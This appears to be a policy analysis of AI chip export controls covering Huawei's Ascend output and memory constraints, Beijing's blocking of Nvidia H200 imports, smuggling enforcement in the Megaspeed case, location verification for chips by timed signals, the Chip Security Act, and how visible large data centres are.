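Industry insiders put SMIC's yield on chips like the Ascend 950 at about 40 per cent. Each 950 has two dies of about 400 square millimetres. At the same defect density, only about 22 per cent of the 665-square-millimetre dies in the older 910C would work (0.4 raised to the power 665/400), and fewer of them fit on a wafer. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller.

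Low yield raises the cost of Ascends but doesn't seem to limit their number. A standard wafer holds roughly 150 dies of 400 square millimetres, so a 40 per cent yield gives 60 good ones. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s expected in 2026 would need about 36,000 wafers, or 3,000 a month. SemiAnalysis puts SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 at 60,000 wafers a month. Phone chips and other designers' processors use some of that, and packaging ruins some good dies, but capacity is still well above what the Ascends need. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) attributes more of the limit to SMIC, where yields are still well below TSMC's.

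HBM is the tighter limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the stockpile was enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips and will run out in 2026, which means the control would take about two years to have its full effect. A government that announces its plans early, or lets them leak, gives buyers time to stockpile.

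SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the capacity it devotes to HBM from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, up from about 120,000 in 2026. Despite this roughly eightfold growth, Huawei's output would still be 1 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia is growing too.

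Epoch AI splits the gap in output into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200.

Epoch AI expects the memory factor to fall to 11 by 2028 and the computing factor to rise to 9, for a combined gap of about 100. Memory would still be the larger factor, but the weaker performance of Huawei's chips, which SMIC's lithography limits, would start to matter more. On very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

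These comparisons measure arithmetic capacity. Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running finished models. By that measure, its output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, compared with 1 per cent for arithmetic. Huawei also links far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a product due at the end of 2026, but it hasn't published the figures needed to judge how well such a system performs.

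### Forecasts of 90 per cent and of 4 per cent

The market research firm TrendForce forecasts, based on its own supply chain checks, that domestic chips will take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 (*China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy*, 2026). Morgan Stanley's chief China economist gave another hopeful forecast, saying his colleagues expected China to reach 50 per cent localisation of GPUs by 2027 or 2028. 24 часа's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian article drawn from Chinese state media, reports his remark but doesn't specify what the 50 per cent is a share of.

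The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article defending export controls, is much more pessimistic about Huawei. Even assuming that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the Council found that Huawei's computing power would fall from 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. Huawei's range is about 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents by TPP, well below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

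These forecasts mostly don't contradict each other. TrendForce counts shares of the chips Chinese companies manage to buy, while the pessimists compare Huawei's output with Nvidia's worldwide. If Chinese designers sell 900,000 chips at home and foreign companies sell 100,000, the domestic share is 90 per cent. But if buyers wanted 3 million chips, Chinese designers met only 30 per cent of demand. Blocking imports raises the domestic share even if domestic production doesn't grow.

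Prices suggest demand is well ahead of supply. The 950PR's price had risen by about 20 per cent by the time Tom's Hardware reported on Huawei's orders. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei later raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and blamed a shortage of components. Companies with all the chips they needed would not pay these higher prices. So a market share near 90 per cent is believable for 2026, but it is little evidence that Chinese companies have replaced the compute they lost.

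### Washington's controls and Beijing's instructions

Nvidia lost the Chinese market in two stages, each caused by a different government. In the first, the United States stopped sales of the H20 chip in April 2025. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s by then, even though Beijing had wanted a domestic chip industry for a decade.

Later that year Washington allowed the H20 again, and then the H200. But by then Beijing had ordered domestic companies to stop using foreign hardware for model development, as Lee reported in November 2025 in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*. That order may also explain some of the renting abroad, which observers usually attribute to American controls alone.

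The H200 comes closest to a natural test, because the United States allowed exports of a chip that was clearly better than anything Huawei sold. American officials hoped that managed sales would slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that imported American chips to buy domestic ones too.

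Chinese authorities blocked most imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. According to AI Central, shipments were deadlocked at customs because American licences required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia's chips only for their operations abroad. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. By May, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, the United States had approved ten buyers for up to 75,000 chips each, but the companies had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. Chinese officials reportedly worried that the chips might have hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through American territory to reach China.

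Sales picked up after the Commerce official said in July that shipments were minimal. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October. That was about 2 per cent of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At the 2024 price of about $28,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 86,000 H200s, which is consistent with a Reuters report that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000.

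Reuters also reported that around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. They would be worth nearly $17 billion, far more than Nvidia recorded as sales that quarter, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold or the number is too high. On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology points out in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping.

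If the Reuters number is right, Beijing kept out as much computing power as Huawei makes in eight months. Its willingness to give up that much for self-sufficiency supports Amodei's claim that nobody can make China dependent on American chips. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* made a similar prediction before the sales began. It argued that exports would do little to slow Chinese chipmakers and would add to China's total compute, because Huawei couldn't meet domestic demand. Beijing's refusal supports the point about Chinese chipmakers. Because of that refusal, the sales added very little compute, so the prediction about total compute went largely untested.

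Supporters of Huang's view can reply that the offer came too late, after the earlier bans had made Beijing wary. But that reply is no reason to expect more sales now to restore China's dependence.

Chinese companies still want American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, where Beijing's instructions allowed it, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them (ChinaTalk, citing a congressional disclosure of 19 November). Those chips would provide more computing power than Huawei's entire output for 2026. The H200 episode is therefore much better evidence of the Chinese government's policy than of what Chinese companies would choose if neither government intervened.

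Beijing is more likely trying to get developers to write for Huawei's software than to protect Huawei's sales, since Huawei can already sell everything it makes. This has worked better for running models than for training them. DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips, and large Chinese cloud companies offered it within hours. But Epoch AI recounts that when DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek now plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s in 2027. Singh reports that other large Chinese companies still rely heavily on Nvidia's CUDA software for training.

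### How far Chinese models lag

Chinese developers have much less compute than American ones, but their models are months behind rather than years. Epoch AI has put the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at about four months; many of these models are Chinese, but not all. The UK's AI Security Institute has found a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. The Institute for Progress puts the gap between the best Chinese and American models at about six and a half months, even though it estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute, according to ServerNews.

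Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, a secondary summary, gives more of the institute's reasoning. A 16-fold advantage would by itself imply a lead of about 13 months, and Chinese developers recover roughly half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. (China has rejected American accusations that its developers do this maliciously.)

Sixteen is four doublings, so on this estimate each doubling of the compute gap adds a little over three months to the lag. If the controls had cut China's compute to a third of what it would have been, they would have added only about five months to the lag before distillation, and perhaps half that afterwards. Controls could therefore reduce compute a lot but delay a comparable model only a little. This estimate makes the strong assumption that the relationship between compute and progress is steady.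 But because some relationship of this kind exists, a six-month lag can't show that the controls failed, since without them the lag might have been three months or nothing.

The lag is also a poor measure of how many people a developer can serve. A company can copy much of a rival's progress by distillation and still lack the chips to run the resulting model for millions of users.

Some of the Chinese models' quality may also come from American chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, alleges that the published weights of six leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group contain numerical patterns left by training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. China's embassy has called separate accusations that Moonshot used restricted chips in third countries "entirely unfounded", Heffernan reports. Even if DePue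 is right, the patterns don't show where the chips were. A developer could have smuggled them or rented them in Malaysia, and several law firms think renting was legal before November 2026.

If the allegation is true, the small lag suggests that Chinese developers kept up partly by getting restricted chips despite the controls, and stricter enforcement might widen the gap. If it is false, they have done remarkably well with worse hardware, and controls on chips matter less than their supporters think. Kyle Chan gave some support to the second reading when he told Congress in April 2026 that scarce compute and capital had pushed Chinese companies towards more efficient models.

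A large lag would not prove much either. Heffernan reports that Goldman Sachs expects big American cloud companies to invest about $764 billion in 2026 and their main Chinese counterparts about $102 billion. With those budgets, American developers would probably be ahead even if chips were freely for sale.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Chinese developers may be keeping up through American compute obtained despite export controls, distillation, better methods or domestic chips. The evidence so far fits each of these explanations. A few kinds of data would help distinguish between them, and companies already hold most of that data.

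| Data | What it would help settle | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Rented compute by customer and ultimate parent | How much Chinese training still uses American chips | Cloud providers and data centres |
| Ascend output by chip and source of memory | Whether Huawei can keep growing without foreign parts | Huawei and its suppliers |
| Share of time that Chinese clusters are busy | Whether domestic chips do useful work or sit idle | Chinese cloud companies |
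| Hardware used to train each leading model | Whether labs with less American compute fall further behind | Developers |
| Queries to American models from suspected distillers | How much of the lag distillation removes | American developers |

The next year should also provide better tests than the H200 did. Foreign data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold need licences by 17 February 2027, and Huawei's stock of foreign memory should run out at about the same time. If BIS enforces the rule and compute is the deciding factor, labs that relied on rented Blackwells should fall further behind over 2027 than labs that didn't. If they all keep pace, distillation and better methods become the likelier explanations for their progress. DeepSeek's V5 would be the most useful case, because a leading model trained mostly on Ascends would show that Chinese chips can do the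 work that developers have so far gone abroad for.

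## Whether a dominant seller helps or obstructs enforcement

Officials who want to keep smuggled AI chips out of China depend on the companies that sell the chips, because a seller knows who placed each order and can refuse future orders. Nvidia's dominance lets officials get most of this help from one company, but it also leaves them with few other sources of help if that company is careless or unwilling.

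### What concentration changes in a simple model

Suppose, for illustration, that each chip producer has a 95 per cent chance of following the export rules, independently of the others. As in the comparison with nuclear suppliers, the chance that all of them comply is much higher when there are few. But if they are all the same size, the expected share of chips sold by producers that break the rules is 5 per cent, regardless of the number of producers.

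| Producers of equal size | Chance that all comply | Expected share of chips from rule-breakers | Chance that rule-breakers sell at least a third of all chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 86% | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | 21% | 5% | about 1 in a million |

Concentration doesn't change how much leaks on average, but it makes one very large failure more likely. Whether that is worse depends on whether officials are more worried about small purchases, since a buyer who wants a few thousand chips is more likely to find a willing producer among thirty, or about a leak big enough to affect the balance of computing power between countries, which is much more likely when a few companies sell everything.

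The model assumes that buyers with something to hide don't seek out the careless producer. In practice they would, which would push the leak above 5 per cent and would count against a market with many producers. The model also assumes that the 0.95 is the same in every market, which is the main point in dispute. A dominant seller can afford a large compliance department and knows that officials are watching it, but it may also expect that no government will punish it severely.

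### How many chips have reached China illegally

ChinaTalk's median estimate of smuggled compute is 452,000 H100-equivalents and Epoch AI's is 660,000, but the top of ChinaTalk's range is seven times the bottom. Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* reports another Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes to hide their destination.

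The two Epoch AI figures are hard to reconcile. If they described the same shipments, the average smuggled chip would have only a third of an H100's computing power. That is possible if the total includes many restricted gaming cards, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, which is about that fast. The estimates in H100-equivalents are better for comparing computing power.

Nvidia has called the problem insignificant. In October 2026 it described the diversion that authorities and journalists had found as tiny next to the capacity China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). By ChinaTalk's median, smuggled chips were a little over 2 per cent of all the AI compute sold worldwide but 16 per cent of China's. A leak that barely registers in Nvidia's sales can therefore matter a good deal to the buyer. (Nvidia was speaking only of documented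 cases, which are naturally fewer than the estimated total.)

Reuters reviewed more than 150 Chinese procurement notices, construction contracts and similar documents. It found existing and planned projects worth over $3 billion that relied on restricted Nvidia chips, according to Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia*. That sum includes buildings and power supply, so it can't be converted into a number of chips.

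Prosecutors have charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations under the current Trump administration, according to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department. The alleged shipments were worth billions of dollars. Most of the public record consists of charges that prosecutors still have to prove, and the departments did not say how many people had been convicted. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in 2025 in one case, which concerned an alleged attempt to send more than $160 million worth of Nvidia processors to China.

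The 452,000 H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's estimate would have cost about $11 billion at $25,000 each. If the charges covered $3 billion of chips, those chips would be roughly a quarter of the estimated flow. The comparison is rough because the alleged sums may include whole servers and inflated prices.

### Megaspeed, from the first inquiry to the blacklist

Megaspeed rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Senators citing press reports said it had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips since June 2024, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026). US officials suspect that some of those chips went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American and local law. No charges against it were public by 1 December 2026.

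According to the joint statement, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That same month Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as quoted in CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*.

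In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, American agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive. The investigation became a criminal one, and the Justice Department later took the lead.

How the Justice Department took over the investigation is in dispute. The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that Nvidia's general counsel contacted Commerce's investigators in August 2025, saying he had permission from a senior Commerce official. The investigators had earlier declined to meet Nvidia, according to *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. Commerce's agents later paused their work at the Justice Department's request.

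This sequence could reflect pressure from Nvidia, but prosecutors also commonly ask other investigators to hold back while they prepare a criminal case. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

The government agencies also disagreed over whether to put Megaspeed on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November 2026 that four agencies had wanted it listed for months and that the decision was up to Commerce. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused Commerce of delaying despite repeated warnings. Commerce has not explained why it waited.

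Huang had resigned the day before Bessent spoke. He later testified that he had a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive from late 2024 until early 2026, a period that overlapped with both the Commerce inquiry and Nvidia's ban on sales to her company. He also said he never gave her sensitive information and learned of the ban only after Nvidia imposed it (Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*).

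On 23 November, hours after Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, BIS announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" that they would become involved in diversion, but did not claim that any had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said blacklisting Megaspeed would do almost nothing. BIS had left out a designation that extends such listings to goods made abroad, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues in response that the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies worldwide, and that the listing means BIS will normally refuse a licence.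 This seems right for the most powerful chips, though weaker ones made abroad may escape the restrictions.

Huang's account of smuggling changed in December. After his closed-door House interview on 1 December, the Democrat Gregory Meeks said Huang had admitted that some chips had been diverted to China. WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Meeks's written statement specified Nvidia chips, but that he told reporters Huang hadn't specifically said so. Two days later, Huang publicly told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," but maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted any.

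### What one seller's records and incentives are worth

The Megaspeed case shows how a dominant seller can help enforcement. Commerce could ask one company for most of the relevant sales records, and within about a month that company had stopped selling to the suspect. The government took another 17 months to impose its own ban. If ten companies had sold comparable chips, Megaspeed could have ordered from the other nine in the meantime.

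But Nvidia's private ban may not have cut Megaspeed off completely. McGuire says the company kept buying chips after Nvidia listed it, and has asked whether the ban covered its subsidiaries. No company's private list binds the server makers and resellers further down the supply chain, where Huang himself thinks the smuggling happens. A government listing is slower but applies to all of them.

Officials also can't treat a seller's assurances as an audit. In October 2026 Huang said Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its processors. Five weeks later he told lawmakers that he didn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold Megaspeed. Others at Nvidia presumably know, and a chief executive under oath has good reason to be cautious. Dan Traficonte of Northeastern University told CBS News that Megaspeed could have got round Nvidia's checks even if Nvidia had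 done everything in its power. Counting the chips in a data centre also doesn't show who is renting them.

Nvidia's commercial incentives may explain why it acted against Megaspeed while denying any wider problem. Megaspeed's reported purchases over more than a year equal about 5 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the single quarter ending in July 2026. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion that quarter, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Losing one doubtful customer costs Nvidia little, but admitting that smuggling is common could lead to rules that cost it much more. Officials should therefore probably trust Nvidia more about individual buyers than about the overall scale of smuggling.

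Other governments have records that could be used to check Nvidia's account. Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether chips imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. Singapore has asked the United States for help tracing server shipments, but RedState reports that sources familiar with the case described limited cooperation from Washington. A dominant seller's records save officials a lot of work, but officials still need customs data and server makers' invoices to confirm those records.

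### How a timed signal can locate a chip

Location verification would reduce the need to rely on anyone's sales records. A server at a known place sends a chip a message and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's distance *d* can't exceed

d = 300 × t/2,

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels through optical fibre at only about two thirds of that speed, so the chip is usually closer still.

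| Round-trip time | Absolute limit on distance | Limit if the signal travels by fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 40 milliseconds | 6,000 km | 4,000 km |

Suppose the server is in Singapore. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out the Chinese mainland and the island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. A reply after 40 milliseconds reveals very little about the chip's location, because the chip could be in Beijing or in the next street on a slow connection. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is, so officials can use a fast reply to prove that a chip is close to a given server. With several servers, they can narrow the area further.

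The timing of a reply proves a chip's location only if that chip sent the reply. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* explains that Nvidia gives each data-centre processor a digital certificate during manufacture, and that the processor uses it to sign its data. If someone extracted the secret signing key, the timing would show the key's location rather than the chip's. Signing also takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 150 kilometres to the maximum distance at which the chip could be.

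Tim Fist, a former engineer quoted in TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China*, expects this method to locate chips at country level. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Malaysia from Singapore. Johor's data centres are so close to Singapore that the extra travel time is a fraction of a millisecond, less than the ordinary variation on the network.

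A missing reply is much harder to interpret than a quick one. Suppose a million chips abroad report regularly, and 1 per cent of them stop replying each month because of faults or maintenance. If smugglers took another 1,000, officials would have 11,000 unresponsive chips to explain, and smuggling would account for only one in eleven. Officials would still need inspectors, though the signals would help them choose which sites to inspect.

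Location checks also don't prevent remote access. A company in Beijing can train a model on chips in Johor, and those chips will still pass every location check. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China got more than twice as much compute from rented chips as from smuggled ones, so even perfect location verification would address the smaller source.

#### New chips and old ones

Nvidia sells most of the AI chips available on the open market, so building location checks into all its new chips would cover most exports without any other company's agreement.

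Chips already sold are harder to track. Nvidia planned to offer its location feature first on Blackwell chips and was still looking for ways to support older ones, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Even if an older chip can run the software, its owner has to install it, which someone who smuggled the chip won't do.

The untracked chips would at least become less important quite quickly. If the computing power of chips sold keeps doubling every nine months, the total ever sold will roughly double in that time too. If every designer took part from a given date, half of all compute ever sold would have location checks after nine months and three quarters after eighteen. If only Nvidia took part, with two thirds of sales, the share would be about a third after nine months and about half after eighteen.

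### Nvidia's change of position

Sponsors of the Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, said the necessary technology already existed. By that December, Nvidia had developed a location feature, but it was optional for customers. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

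Nvidia had been more confident in private, according to Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill who used to design chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

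The two positions may be compatible, because an association represents many companies, some of which may find tracking harder than Nvidia does. But the trade groups also argued that the technology needed testing at a global scale before it became compulsory. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, calls this a catch-22 because the same groups opposed deploying the technology. Nvidia was better placed than anyone to run that test and could have started without a law.

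Nvidia has also lobbied against related bills. Eastland reports that in 2025 it led a campaign, with White House support, to remove the Gain AI Act from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies priority over Chinese customers in buying AI chips, so it concerned supply rather than smuggling. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. That sum, if correct, is less than a thousandth of what Chinese customers paid Nvidia in one recent quarter.

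On 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to verify the location of their chips with its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets operators prove the chips' identity and location during BIS audits. Nvidia also promised physical checks after delivery and a new chief compliance officer who will report to Huang and the board.

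According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, the customer installs a small program on its servers, which sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The software doesn't track chips by satellite and can't switch them off remotely. The same report says Nvidia has been asking neoclouds for assurances that restricted companies won't use their chips remotely. Those assurances at least address the rental problem, though they rely on contracts rather than measurement.

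Fleet Intelligence so far covers more than 100,000 processors, around 2 per cent of the number Epoch AI estimates Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which generations of chips it includes or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The requirement applies only to neoclouds, so a smuggler who buys servers through a chain of resellers may never have to install the software.

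The timing suggests that outside pressure matters a great deal. Nvidia kept location checks voluntary for a year and a half after the bill was introduced, then changed course within weeks of a scandal and days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to testify. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, says Huang has also begun to soften his opposition to anti-smuggling bills, according to Infokava's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang testifies for nearly 12 hours*.

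### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, still pending as part of the defence bill, would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips that go abroad.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that a House committee approved in March 2026. That version would give Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and let it choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who says she has no legal expertise, objects that inspections are of little use if the owner knows when they are coming and can move things beforehand. This is a good objection, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason, but Commerce could address it in its own rules.

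The mechanisms under discussion differ in what they can establish and how close they are to use.

| Mechanism | What it can do | How close it is to use |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Confirm that chips are present on the day | In use by BIS and Nvidia |
| Company attestation | Make a false statement easier to punish | An option in the bill |
| Timed signals | Confirm that a chip is within a certain distance | Prototypes on H100s; Nvidia's software measures network delay |
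| Operating licence | Let a chip run only with a valid licence | Foster plans a bill in 2027 |
| Throttling | Make a diverted chip less useful | An earlier draft left it for later study |

Timed signals look like the best of the nearly ready options. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026 that they were also the cheapest, according to the first Infobae article. But they can only show where a chip is. An operating licence could stop a diverted chip from working, but it would also give its issuer power over every customer's data centre. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the earlier draft of the bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process.

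### One company's tool or a common standard

Nvidia can introduce a tool much faster than an industry can agree on a standard. It already has the software, the customers and the certificates in its chips, and a neocloud that wants its next shipment has a strong reason to cooperate. A dominant seller helps enforcement most by making a technical requirement nearly universal through its contracts.

If only one company tracks its chips, smugglers can turn to another's. AMD shipped about 900,000 H100-equivalents at an annual rate in the last quarter of 2025, twice ChinaTalk's median estimate for all the smuggled compute in China. So even if Nvidia tracked its chips perfectly, there would be enough untracked supply to replace the smuggled ones, provided the buyers could find willing sellers and adapt their software. A legal requirement would cover both companies. Google reportedly uses a similar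 method to guard its TPUs against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, which suggests that Nvidia isn't the only designer able to comply.

Nvidia would also control the evidence about its own compliance. Its servers would receive the signals, its engineers would decide which were suspicious, and it would lose sales if they found violations. A standard could instead require that BIS or an independent body run the servers, with Nvidia supplying only the on-chip component. Foreign customers might still distrust this arrangement. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a back door, which Nvidia denies, and a server run by the US government would be unlikely to ease that concern.

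A standard that many companies have to accept may also be weak. Any designers that can't support timed signals have a reason to press for audits or attestations to count as equivalent. The March text would allow this, since any one of the listed mechanisms could be enough. Commerce could avoid a weak standard by setting a performance test, such as proving a chip's distance from an approved server to within 500 kilometres, and letting each designer decide how to pass.

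Separate designs would also limit the damage from a technical flaw, much as in the model with thirty producers. If every chip used Nvidia's software, one stolen signing key or programming error could hide diversion across most of the market. At least one of ten different systems would probably be flawed, but officials would be unable to track a smaller share of chips when it failed. Officials would also have to test and maintain access to all ten, which BIS would struggle to do without more engineers.

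## Whether large training runs stay visible

Location software can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Concentrated production helps officials count chips as they leave the factory. After that, whether officials can see a large training run depends on who holds the chips and how many the run needs. Ownership is still concentrated, but the number of chips needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling.

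### Who holds the chips and who uses them

Google holds about 25 per cent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, more than any other company, and about three quarters of that is in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. It is one of the five American companies that together owned 71 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025. In ChinaTalk's April count, chips inside China, including smuggled ones, came to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 9 per cent of the 20 million sold worldwide. (These shares aren't strictly comparable, because American companies keep some of their chips abroad.)

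The companies that own chips often aren't the ones that train models on them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used for all purposes in December 2025.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
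| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, less than a third of the 20 million sold. Much of the rest is used for other work, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see. Even at these five developers, training a new model takes up only part of the compute. In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

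An official concerned only with the frontier still has a manageable task, because seven American companies own most of the chips these five developers use. But a complete list of chip owners would not show how large any one training run was.

### What satellites, power meters and sales records can show

The largest AI data centres are very hard to hide. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through company announcements, news reports, social media and existing databases, then studies each one using satellite images and building permits. It can often infer a site's IT power (the power its computing hardware can draw) from the cooling equipment outside. When it knows the number and type of chips, it uses the more reliable method of multiplying the chip count by the server power per chip.

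Epoch AI's latest ranking covers 99 sites with a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest account for more than a quarter of that.

| Data centre | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
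| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

These figures change quickly. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. Its estimate was the same on 6 November, when Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked the site second to New Carlisle. The newer figure is almost a third higher. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

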